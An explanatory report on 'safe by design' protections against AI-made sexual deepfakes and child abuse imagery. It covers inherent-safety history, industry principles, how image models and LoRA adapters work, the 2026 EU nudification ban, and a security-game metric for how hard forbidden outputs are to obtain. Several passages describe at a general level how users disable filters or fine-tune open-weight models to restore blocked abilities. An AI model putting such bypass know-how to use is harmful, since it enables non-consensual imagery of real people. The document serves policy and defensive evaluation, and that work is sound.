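# Safe by Design as a Protection Against Harmful Generative AI Outputs

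## What safe by design means for generative AI

Safe by design is the principle that developers should prevent harm through the way they build and release a system. Regulators and child-safety groups also call it "safety by design". In generative AI, which produces pictures, video, sound or text on request, much of the work on the principle concerns deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or voice recordings of identifiable people. In *Deepfake Defences* (2024), the British communications regulator Ofcom concluded from admittedly thin evidence that sexual deepfakes are among the most common kinds online, and that women are overwhelmingly the targets. Sexual deepfakes are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or nude imagery of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Those that show children are AI CSAM,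 child sexual abuse material made wholly or partly with AI.

In its strictest sense, "safe by design" describes a generative model that lacks the ability to produce a harmful output, but companies and regulators also use the phrase for a model that has the ability and relies on a filter to block it. For example, a user might upload a picture of a clothed colleague to two image editors that follow typed instructions, and ask each for a version without the clothes. The first editor's model never learned what a nude body looks like, so it can't produce a nude. The second editor's model did learn this, but a filter catches the request and the service refuses. If the filter misreads a request, the company loosens it, or someone obtains the model without it, the second model will make the picture, while the first still can't.

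### From chemical plants to image models

The strict sense of "safe by design" comes from chemical engineering. In 1974, temporary piping between two reactors failed at a works in Flixborough, England, and released 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour. The cloud exploded, killing 28 people and destroying much of the plant. According to the American engineers' society NSPE, until 1977 the industry tried to control hazards with better procedures, more interlocks and better emergency plans. In a lecture that year titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI argued that the lesson of Flixborough was to change the process so that the hazard disappears, or shrinks until it no longer needs elaborate protection.

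Engineers now call this inherently safer design. Dennis Hendershot's 2012 article on its fundamentals in the magazine CEP sorts safety measures into four kinds. Inherent measures remove the hazard or greatly reduce it. Passive measures contain it without relying on a device to work. Active measures, such as alarms, shutdown systems and sprinklers, have to work at the right moment. Procedural measures rely on rules and training. Hendershot considers inherent and passive measures the most robust, but thinks any serious programme should include all four.

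Some of the cautions in that literature apply to AI almost unchanged. A process is inherently safer only with respect to a specific hazard, and a change that removes one hazard can add another. An image model that cannot draw a nude may still draw a politician taking a bribe. Sometimes the dangerous property is also the useful one. Hendershot's example is gasoline, which is useful because it burns. Painters and medical illustrators likewise have good reason to depict nude bodies. Kletz wanted designers to ask whether they needed large stocks of dangerous material, but he never proposed banning plants that had them. Designers had until then given "no conscious thought to the size of the inventory", and some developers assembled the first big image datasets with similarly little thought.

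Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, developed its Safety by Design programme for digital services in consultation with industry. The programme has three principles: the provider's responsibility for safety, the user's power and autonomy, and transparency with accountability. In August 2023 eSafety applied it to generative AI in a position statement. In the announcement of that statement, *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant warned that relying on regulation after the fact could become "a huge game of whack-a-troll". She also said eSafety had that month received its first reports of students using the technology to make sexual content and bully other students with it.

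The measures in the announcement include well-resourced safety teams, age assurance, red-teaming before release (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), routes for escalating cases to the police, and outside audits. All are sensible, but none removes an ability from a model. By 2023, the phrase had come to cover many measures that Kletz would have classed as active or procedural. It is used just as loosely in the British debate. Glitch's *A Safety-By-Design Code of Practice* quotes the UK Online Safety Act's aim for services to be "safe by design", but 5Rights Foundation's *Safety by Design Code of Practice* starts from the complaint that people agree on the principle and are much less clear about which measures it requires.

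### The 2024 principles

The fullest attempt to specify which measures safe by design requires, at least for image generators, came in April 2024 in a set of principles from two American non-profits: Thorn, which builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology. Thorn (2024) announced that ten companies had committed to the principles that month: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July. Teleperformance, an outsourcing company, promised to help its clients meet the principles. The signatories also agreed to publish their progress.

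There are nine principles, three for each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | What the signatories undertake |
| --- | --- |
| Develop | Source training data responsibly and keep abuse material out of it; stress-test the model throughout development and feed the findings back into training; give outputs a traceable origin that holds up against people trying to remove it |
| Deploy | Guard the product against abusive content and conduct; assess models before hosting them, including other people's models; encourage developers to take ownership of safety and document what they did |
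| Maintain | Keep services from spreading access to harmful tools, such as models made for abuse; invest in research; fight abuse material on their own platforms |

Under these, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) recommends 23 measures and grades them by expected effect, 16 as "significant" and seven as "incremental". Sourcing training data carefully and checking requests and outputs are both graded significant. Telling customers that they may not use the model for abuse is graded incremental. The grades are estimates, and people from Stability AI and Civitai helped write the paper, but the ranking is close to what a process engineer would have guessed.

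Image models can combine things they learned separately, which researchers call composition. For example, a model can draw an astronaut on a horse without ever having seen one. A developer can therefore remove every abusive picture from a dataset and still end up with a model able to produce AI CSAM, because the model learned about adult sexual content from some pictures and about children from others. Thorn asks developers to keep these two kinds of pictures apart in training data. It asks this of open-source developers in particular, and asks only closed organisations to check requests and outputs, because open-source developers can't check them once other people run the model themselves.

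Strictly, the principles cover only children. The paper invites readers to consider how the principles might apply to adult NCII, which the signatories' commitments do not cover.

### Absent, guarded, forbidden

Safe by design comes in three strengths. In the strongest form, the model cannot make the picture. In the middle form, the model can make it but a safeguard restricts this ability, as in the editor with the filter. In the weakest form, the model can make it and the only restriction is a licence or terms of use that the user has clicked through. These forms correspond roughly to Kletz's inherent, active and procedural measures.

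Thorn makes the same first distinction. Its safety assessment separates models that cannot generate AI CSAM from those that can, then divides the capable models into those that do it when explicitly asked, those that do it inadvertently, and those that somebody has optimised for it. Thorn advises providers never to host the optimised models, and to fix the other capable models before hosting them. If retraining or editing a model is impractical, Thorn's fallback is to keep it on the provider's own servers, where filters can work and nobody can download it.

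It is hard to show that a model cannot produce harmful material. Thorn keeps a set of prompts known to draw abuse material out of capable models, and warns that passing this test does not guarantee that a model is incapable. One bad output is enough to prove the capability exists, but even a thousand clean outputs don't rule it out, because the next one could be harmful.

Heavily filtering training data may also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, which Thorn concedes is a possible side effect of over-sanitised data. The size of this loss is an empirical question, and it may differ a good deal between nudity, which is a broad visual category, and narrower targets.

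### Inside an image model

To see where each kind of measure can act, it helps to know the parts. The common design for a text-to-image model has three.

A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. An autoencoder has one half that compresses images and another that expands them again. In the first Stable Diffusion models, which Stability AI released in 2022, an image of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers to represent, and its compressed form takes 16,384. The denoising network sits between the text encoder and the autoencoder and generates the image entirely in the compressed form.

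Developers train the denoising network on captioned images, often hundreds of millions of them or more. For each one, the training program compresses the image to x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

Here āₜ sets the blend. Near 1 the picture is almost clean, near 0 it is almost pure static. The network receives the noisy version xₜ, the noise level t and the encoded caption c, and has to guess which noise went in. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights θ, to shrink the squared error

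‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

over an enormous number of repetitions. A network that guesses well has, in effect, learned what pictures with a given caption tend to look like, since that is what lets it tell picture from static.

To generate an image, the program runs this process backwards. It starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise given the user's prompt, removes a portion, and repeats, typically a few dozen times. The autoencoder then expands the result into pixels. Many newer models differ in detail, for instance by predicting the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself, but their components have similar roles.

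None of the three parts contains a list of subjects the model may draw. The ability to draw a nude is spread over the same weights as the ability to draw a shirt. A developer who wants to remove the ability to draw nudes can leave the relevant pictures out of the training data (data filtering) or alter the trained weights so that the model no longer produces such content (concept erasure). Both are development-time restrictions, because they limit what the model itself can produce and the developer applies them before release. Deployment safeguards sit outside the three parts. One filter may check the prompt before it reaches the text encoder, and another may check the finished image before the user sees it, but neither changes the model's weights.

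An image editor takes a photograph as input along with the text. The autoencoder compresses the photograph, and the denoising network uses both inputs to keep some of the picture and redraw the rest. A plain text-to-image model can produce a likeness only of people it saw often in training, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early misuse of Stable Diffusion concentrated on celebrities. With an editor, the user supplies the likeness in the photograph, so blocking famous names does not protect a classmate. The editor has to supply only the body, so whether it can make these deepfakes depends on whether its model can draw bodies.

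### Who holds the weights

A closed model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through the provider's service. The weights of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and modify it.

The usual way of changing them is fine-tuning, further training on a small set of examples. Full fine-tuning of a large model takes serious hardware, so most hobbyists make an adapter instead, commonly of a type known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A weight matrix W of 1,024 by 1,024 has about a million entries. The adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices,

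W′ = W + BA,

where B is 1,024 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,024. Together they hold 16,384 numbers, a sixty-fourth of the original. The result is a small file that gives the model a new style or subject, and people can share it like any other file. Civitai, the largest site for exchanging image models of this sort, reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters there in 2024, a figure that Kamachee and colleagues cite. They also describe Civitai as by a large margin the most prominent distributor of models that specialise in sexual content. Civitai is a signatory of the 2024 principles as well. The two facts are compatible on paper, since the principles are about children.

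Two image models released in 2022 show how releasing a model's weights affects its safeguards. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April as a closed model. It reported filtering sexual images out of the training data, blocking explicit prompts and celebrity names, screening outputs and suspending suspicious users. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual deepfakes of individuals. Stable Diffusion 1.0 followed in August with open weights, a licence and a filter for sexual images. Nobody could enforce the licence in practice, and users who downloaded the model could trivially disable the filter. The model was trained on LAION-5B, a weakly curated web collection that contained a substantial amount of pornography and some child abuse material. Derivatives of the model became effective tools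 for making NCII.

This comparison is a poor experiment because the two releases differed in training data, guards and who held the weights, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered. The narrower point about guards is hard to dispute. Once users have the weights on their own machines, they can ignore a filter about as easily as a clause in the licence, so the middle strength of safe by design protects no better than the weakest.

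Even leaving an ability out of a generative model can offer weaker protection than inherent safety does in a chemical plant. In *Chemical Engineering Progress*, Hendershot describes an inherent safety feature as one so fundamental to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. This is a strong guarantee for a chemical plant, because changing the process means rebuilding the plant. For an open-weight model, changing the process can mean loading an adapter. Leaving an ability out of such a model makes it harder to restore, and how much harder depends on the method used.

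### Three routes to a sexual deepfake

People who make sexual deepfakes with current tools get them in one of three ways.

Some abusers request harmful content from a mainstream assistant, a general chatbot or image service that a large company runs for the public, as users did with xAI's Grok. This requires no skill, and the provider sees every request.

Others use a nudify tool, an app, site or bot that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Ofcom put the number of nudify apps at more than 95 in 2024, some with several pricing tiers. The firm Graphika counted over 24 million unique visitors to the sites of 34 such providers in September 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues. These tools also take no effort to use, and in this case the company running the service wants the picture made.

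The remaining route is to run an open-weight model privately, with an adapter for sexual content, a particular person's likeness, or both. No provider sees the requests. By late 2022, one personalisation method needed only three to five photographs of a person. Running a model privately takes more patience than the other routes, but less each year as hobbyists package the work into ready-made interfaces.

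The routes share plumbing. Ofcom notes that some of the bespoke deepfake apps run on open models that their makers deliberately fine-tuned for harmful content, and that some deepfake sites run on closed models whose safeguards somebody has bypassed. Kamachee and colleagues draw the whole thing as a supply chain, from developers through model-sharing platforms to the people who modify models and on to the apps. The developers and the platforms are the narrow points in it. The measures therefore have quite different reach:

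| Kind of measure | Mainstream assistant | Nudify tool | Open-weight model with adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability absent from the model | Yes | Only if the tool's maker builds on that model and does not restore the ability | Partly: the user must restore the ability first |
| Filters on requests and outputs | Yes | No: the operator decides whether to have any | No: the user can remove them |
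| Terms of use | Yes, if the provider suspends offenders | No | Hardly: nobody can see a breach |
| Removal by app stores, search engines and model-sharing sites | Rarely relevant | Yes | Yes, for models and adapters not yet downloaded |

The first column is the easy case because a provider with a closed model can use every measure at once. If its assistant digitally undresses people on request, the provider had the means to prevent it.

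The usual safeguard, a filter installed by the operator, does not work for nudify tools, because no operator installs a filter against its own product. Upstream, a developer can still decline to release a model that draws nudes well, and others can cut the tool off from its customers downstream. Thorn rates it a significant measure for search engines to delist services that nudify images of children, and Ofcom records that Apple removed three nudification apps from its store after pressure from campaigners and journalists. Laws aimed at the tools themselves, such as the EU's ban on nudification apps, also work downstream.

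When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the only development-time measure that can limit misuse is building the model without the harmful ability. This works only for models that developers have not yet released, since people still have copies of the Stable Diffusion files from 2022. A later model without the ability protects people to the extent that abusers want its better images and find the ability hard to restore.

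Video follows the same pattern a few years behind. Kamachee and colleagues searched six Reddit forums for mentions of ten open-weight video model families. One family, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for about 40% of the hits on the three sexual forums and 16% on the three general ones. Search hits are a crude proxy for use, and use for sexual content in general is a crude proxy for NCII, but the concentration suggests that a few developers' choices have much of the influence in video as well.

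Some recent models can clone a person's voice from a few seconds of speech. According to one safety technology firm cited by Ofcom, the cost of a clone fell within a year from more than $10,000 to a few dollars. Voice models are harder to make safe by design than image models. A developer of image models can try to leave out nudity, but a fraudulent phone call has no comparable category to exclude, because its words are ordinary and the harm lies in whose voice speaks them. An inherently safe voice model would be unable to imitate any particular person, which would also make it useless to the patients with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, who now use synthetic copies of their own voices.

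## Setting the requirement in law and in numbers

Before developers can design harmful outputs out of a model, somebody has to decide which outputs count as harmful and how hard they must be to obtain. The European Union has gone furthest in deciding which outputs count as harmful. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a ban on AI-made non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban uses words such as "reasonable" and "adequate" to set how hard these outputs must be to obtain, but researchers have proposed a way to express that difficulty in numbers.

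### The European ban

The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Legislators added it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant mostly to simplify the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and the Council, which represents the member governments, first introduced it in March 2026. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, traces the idea to members of the European Parliament and thinks the sexual deepfakes that users made with Grok early in 2026 drew the most public attention to the problem. The Parliament adopted its own amendments to the package on 26 March. By May the two institutions had reached a deal, summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The amendments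 entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until December to adapt their systems.

The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the ban and should have used the Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. Because of this speed, the Commission only began consulting on what the new terms mean on the day they became binding.

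The amended Article 5, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds two prohibitions on "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain AI systems. The NCII prohibition covers any system that "generates or manipulates" realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has consented to the making of that material, and the consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The AI CSAM prohibition uses the definition of the material in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It applies regardless of consent and exempts only people with a legal right to handle such material, such as police investigators.

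The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains these terms in its recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. Intimate parts include genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. "Realistic" refers to the person, so a believable body in an absurd setting still counts, but a cartoon does not. The ban on NCII does not cover nudes that depict no particular person, edits to an existing intimate picture that only change the background or brightness, or realistic pictures of partly undressed people in which no intimate parts show. The ban therefore does not cover editing a picture of a colleague to put her in a bikini, even though this can humiliate her.

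### Whom the ban binds

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, whether paid or free. The rules apply to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

The ban on use covers only deployers who set out to make the forbidden material. A marketing agency that did so would break it, but under this exclusion, a teenager at home who uses an AI tool to make a nude image of a classmate is probably not a deployer. Prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law, which the regulation doesn't change. The ban mainly targets the company that made the tool available to the teenager.

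The ban applies to providers in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make the forbidden material. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a site's advertisement that it undresses people in photographs is evidence of that purpose. Such a tool can still be lawful if it works only with consent, but under the recitals its provider should have a reliable way to obtain and demonstrate that consent.

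The second situation concerns general-purpose tools, such as image editors, that meet two conditions. First, the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". Second, the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that "reliably prevent" that output and correct misuse once somebody observes or reports it.

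A provider can therefore sell a model capable of generating nudes, as long as its safeguards are good enough. The recitals expressly allow providers to develop that ability. They list data cleaning as one possible safeguard, alongside refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, abuse detection and channels for reporting misuse. The law does not require that a model lack the ability, so it is a safe-by-design law only in the looser sense.

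Open-weight models fit this scheme awkwardly. The Act exempts much open-source software, but not systems that fall under Article 5. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed a ban but wanted it to spare legitimate uses. Koever reports that the group also warned that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and hand the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. In Koever's reading, the final rules meet that concern because anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model has made a new system and is responsible for it.

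That works against a company that sells the altered model, but it helps less against a person who alters one at home for private use. It also leaves open what counts as a "significant technical modification". If neither deleting a safety filter nor loading someone else's adapter is significant, a developer who publishes a capable model has to foresee both. It is also unclear whether Article 5 covers a developer who publishes only the weights, because it prohibits certain AI *systems*, and the Act separately defines a general-purpose AI *model* as something that others can build into systems.

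### How good is adequate?

Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden output. The recitals are less strict, treating measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The law does not specify a prevention rate, a set of test prompts or the skill of the person trying to bypass the safeguards.

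A developer can fairly object that this is too vague to build to. If an image editor refuses 999 of every 1,000 requests to undress someone, it is unclear whether that counts as reliable prevention, only a sufficient reduction, or neither. A statute could reasonably omit a numerical threshold, since a figure written in 2026 would soon be out of date and is unlikely to suit both a start-up's photo app and an assistant with a billion users, but someone would then have to set the threshold elsewhere.

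The Commission has not yet done so. It published general guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices in February 2025, before these two bans existed. According to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026), the Commission's consultation on draft additions covering the bans runs from 2 December 2026 to 8 January 2027. Until the Commission adopts a final version, providers have to work from the statutory wording, the recitals and a draft.

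Even a clear standard would be hard to check from outside. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main concession to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, reporting for Indicator, tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-made picture to avoid using a real person's photograph. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

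This is strong evidence that the sites can make the pictures, but weaker evidence that they break the law, because the woman in the test picture did not exist and so nobody's consent was missing. A site could check consent for real people and accept synthetic ones without it. It's hard to believe that many do, but an outside tester can't confirm this without uploading a real person's photograph. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either to see fully how the sites process uploaded images, or to have legal protection for testing with donated photographs.

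### Fines and enforcers

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This is sensible for most small firms, but it is a problem in this market because a nudify business that takes in €2 million a year could be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. Losing access to the European market is probably a bigger threat to such a business.

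Each member state has a market surveillance authority to enforce the prohibitions. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Koever reports that it has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the Act. The Commission's AI Office coordinates, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that the Office has exclusive competence over some systems. It is much too early to judge any of these bodies by one morning's test of ten websites, but the operators are often hard to identify and may have no office in Europe where a fine could be sent.

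The Commission has therefore also approached the companies through which people find the tools. Techkoll reports that the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking whether nudify apps are available or spreading on their services and what they have done about it. It sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which covers what platforms carry rather than how developers build models.

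### Tools and content in other countries' laws

Laws elsewhere also differ in whether they restrict a tool before anyone has made a picture with it or apply only once someone has noticed a picture.

The UK has concentrated on tools built for abuse and on the people who use them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In February 2025, the government announced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for child sexual abuse. *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, reported that the bill containing this offence was in its late stages in the House of Lords in March 2026 and likely to receive Royal Assent within weeks. On the abuse of adults, Digital Watch's *UK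 regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* lists nudification tools among the subjects of recent British legislation. A possession offence can cover someone who keeps an abusive adapter on a home computer, whom the EU's ban on use probably misses. It does much less to address a general image editor with poor safeguards, because nobody made or adapted it for abuse.

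The British rules on content are separate. Ofcom is changing its codes to recommend that certain platforms use hash matching to detect illegal intimate images. The software converts each picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known illegal images. Ofcom expected the change to take effect in autumn 2026, subject to Parliament's approval. Hash matching helps detect known pictures when someone uploads them again, but it can't identify a newly generated picture because its fingerprint isn't on any list.

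In Australia, a binding industry standard now supplements eSafety's voluntary Safety by Design programme. Since December 2024, the standard, made under the Online Safety Act, has required high-risk generative AI services and platforms that distribute models to take steps against child abuse material and some other extreme content. It is unusual because it imposes a duty on design and explicitly covers model-sharing sites. But its categories were not designed to address non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults. In September 2025, the Australian government promised separate legislation to restrict access to nudify tools.

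American federal law deals mainly with the images themselves. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images (NCII), including AI-made fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. This gives a victim who finds a deepfake on a social network a much stronger claim than before. But the Act puts no duty on the company whose model generated the image, and it cannot help someone who doesn't know the image exists.

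The Internet Watch Foundation found no US federal law that explicitly criminalises image generators built to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Prosecutors can charge a person who makes AI CSAM under child abuse laws if it depicts a real child, and under obscenity law if it is entirely synthetic. One district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession. The STOP CSAM Act, which senators reintroduced in May 2025, would widen the liability of companies that host, store or promote the material, so it also addresses content rather than the tools that generate it. The EU may go further, since a revised child abuse directive, still under negotiation in March 2026, would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing or offering models designed to produce CSAM.

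Of these regimes, only the EU's second test and the Australian standard require much of a developer whose product has an innocent purpose, and neither sets a numerical target.

### A security game

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that could be used to set a numerical requirement. They devised it to judge whether removing pictures of children from training data prevents AI-generated CSAM, but it works for any forbidden output. They borrowed the approach from cryptography, where designers describe an attacker, define what counts as winning, and call a system insecure if the attacker wins with more than negligible probability.

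One round of the game has four steps:

1. The attacker alters the model M by some method T, which gives M′ = T(M). An attacker who can't alter the model, or doesn't bother, uses M as it is.
2. The attacker draws a prompt p and the starting noise z from a chosen strategy.
3. The model generates an image x = M′(p, z).
4. A judge labels the image. The attacker wins if the label L(x) is the one the attacker wanted.

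The judge's label can cover more than the image's category. An abuser who wants a deepfake of a particular person wins only if the image is recognisable as that person, and perhaps only if it also looks real. Each extra requirement makes winning harder, so a developer has to state the requirements before quoting a result.

Call the probability of winning one round r. If the rounds are independent, the attacker fails n times in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The number of attempts needed to succeed with probability at least α is therefore the smallest n for which

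1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α,

which for r and α between 0 and 1 is the same as n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r).

At α = 0.95, the attacker makes enough attempts to have at least a 95% chance of getting at least one picture. If one attempt in five works (r = 0.2), the attacker needs 14 attempts, because the chance is 0.945 after 13 and 0.956 after 14. If one attempt in a thousand works, the attacker needs 2,995 attempts, which take a little over four hours at five seconds an image.

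| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for 95% | Time at five seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 70 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4.2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 173 days |
| 1 in 42 million | about 126 million | about 20 years |

The third row describes the image editor that refuses 999 requests in 1,000. A patient person with a script could get past it in an afternoon, even though that refusal rate would look excellent in a company's safety report. The last row uses 20 years, which Creţu and colleagues give as an example of a long enough delay. Reaching it requires a failure rate below one in 42 million, and an attacker with 100 machines would still cut the delay to about ten weeks.

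A published unsafe output rate is the share of images generated from a stated set of prompts that a stated judge classifies as unsafe. It is a different quantity from r. Suppose 999 of a test's 1,000 prompts never produce an unsafe image and one always does. The unsafe output rate is 0.1%, but r is 1 for an attacker who knows that one prompt. Abusers share the prompts that work, so an average over a mixed set of prompts can make a model look safer than it is.

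A tester can also use the same formula to put an upper limit on r after a clean result. If a model produces no forbidden image in 2,995 independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that r for that strategy is below one in a thousand. After only a thousand clean attempts, the limit is about three in a thousand. Showing by plain sampling that r is below one in 42 million would take 126 million clean images, and a judge would have to check each one.

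The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures and change their prompts, so it probably makes a model look safer than it is. The result also holds only for the strategy tested. Creţu and colleagues would ideally call a model secure only if no strategy could win, but nobody can prove that with current theory or test every prompt with every noise pattern.

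Judging the outputs is also difficult, particularly under the European definition of NCII. A person or a program can look at a picture and decide whether it is realistic, depicts an identifiable person and exposes intimate parts, but can't tell from the picture whether that person consented. A provider has to establish consent by other means or count every realistic nude of an identifiable person as a failure by the model. The second option is simpler but blocks some lawful pictures.

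### Counting attempts or counting the cost of alteration

Time gives a common scale for closed and open-weight models. Let t₁ be the time it takes to alter the model, t₂ the time to generate and check one image, and Q the number of attempts from the formula above. The developer picks a minimum delay t_max and then needs

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max.

For a closed model, t₁ is normally zero because users can't alter the weights. All the protection has to come from Q, so the number of attempts is the right measure. The provider can also see the attempts, an advantage the formula leaves out. If a service suspends an account after 50 suspicious requests and r is one in a thousand, an abuser has about a 5% chance of getting a picture before the suspension. If r is one in five, the abuser almost certainly gets one. Account limits are therefore effective only when r is already low, and they are less effective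 if opening a new account is easy.

A company with very many users also needs to consider the total number of abusive pictures produced, because a low success rate does not help the people who appear in them. If one in a thousand abusive requests succeeds, a million requests will produce about a thousand pictures, even if no abuser tries more than once.

For an open-weight model, Q can be nearly irrelevant because an attacker can alter the model first. Suppose a model yields a forbidden picture only once in a million attempts, which would take 173 days. If an hour of fine-tuning raises the rate to one in five, the attacker needs only that hour plus 70 seconds. Creţu and colleagues report that existing methods of alteration take less than an hour on graphics processors that anyone can rent cheaply. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore be judged by t₁. Creţu and colleagues'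 target is that altering the model should take roughly as much effort as training it from scratch.

Even an hour may overstate the protection, because only one person has to spend that hour making the adapter. Once that person uploads it, t₁ for everyone else is the time it takes to download a small file. Someone still has to make a separate adapter for each victim's likeness, but the Internet Watch Foundation says 20 to 30 pictures and as little as 15 minutes of training are enough.

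Some closed models need both measures. A few providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers alter a model without holding its weights. The provider can inspect the training pictures and refuse the job, but if it accepts, the low success rate it measured on the original model is weak evidence of the altered model's rate.

The two quantities correspond fairly well to the European test for general tools. Q bears on whether an output is "reproducible", and t₁ on whether obtaining it requires "significant technical modification". The Commission could use its guidelines to set a minimum for each, given a specified attacker and judge. If it treated an hour of fine-tuning as significant, most developers of open-weight models could meet the requirement with the models they already publish.

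## Filtering unsafe images out of the training data

Data cleaning, or data filtering, acts earliest of the safeguards listed in the recitals to the European ban. If a model could produce forbidden images only after training on pictures of the same thing, filtering out those pictures would make it safe by design in the strictest sense. In a controlled experiment published in May 2026, filtering made models produce unsafe images less often, but even the most heavily filtered model still produced them.

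### From a definition to a threshold

The developer first defines "unsafe". A rule against sexual images may cover only pornography, or also swimsuit advertisements and Renaissance paintings of Venus. A classifier, which is a smaller model trained on examples that people have labelled, then gives every image a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rule. The developer chooses a threshold, deletes the images that score above it, and trains the generator from scratch on the rest, because a generator already trained on the deleted images would keep what it learned from them. A badly chosen threshold is expensive because the developer has to pay for the training run before seeing how the threshold affects the finished model.

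In practice, no threshold removes every unsafe image and keeps every harmless one. Take an invented dataset of 100 million images, of which 1 million are unsafe:

| Threshold | Unsafe images deleted | Unsafe images missed | Harmless images lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: catches 99% of unsafe images, wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones | 990,000 | 10,000 | 3,960,000 |
| Lenient: catches 80% of unsafe images, wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones | 800,000 | 200,000 | 198,000 |

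The strict threshold deletes about 5% of the dataset, and four in five of the deleted images are harmless. The classifier isn't especially inaccurate, but harmless images outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them removes millions of images. The lenient threshold keeps nearly all of those harmless images but leaves 200,000 unsafe ones in the training data.

### A short history, 2022 to 2024

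The best-known filters were built for models that are long outdated, but their developers ran into problems that anyone filtering a dataset still faces.

OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures it used to train DALL·E 2. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how staff trained a classifier, starting with a few hundred examples of each category, then asked people to label the pictures it was most likely to get wrong. To find unsafe images it missed, they searched for pictures similar to its known mistakes. They set a strict threshold, reasoning that a developer can always teach a model something later but will struggle to remove what it has already learned. The filter removed roughly 5% of the dataset, mostly images that did not break OpenAI's rules.

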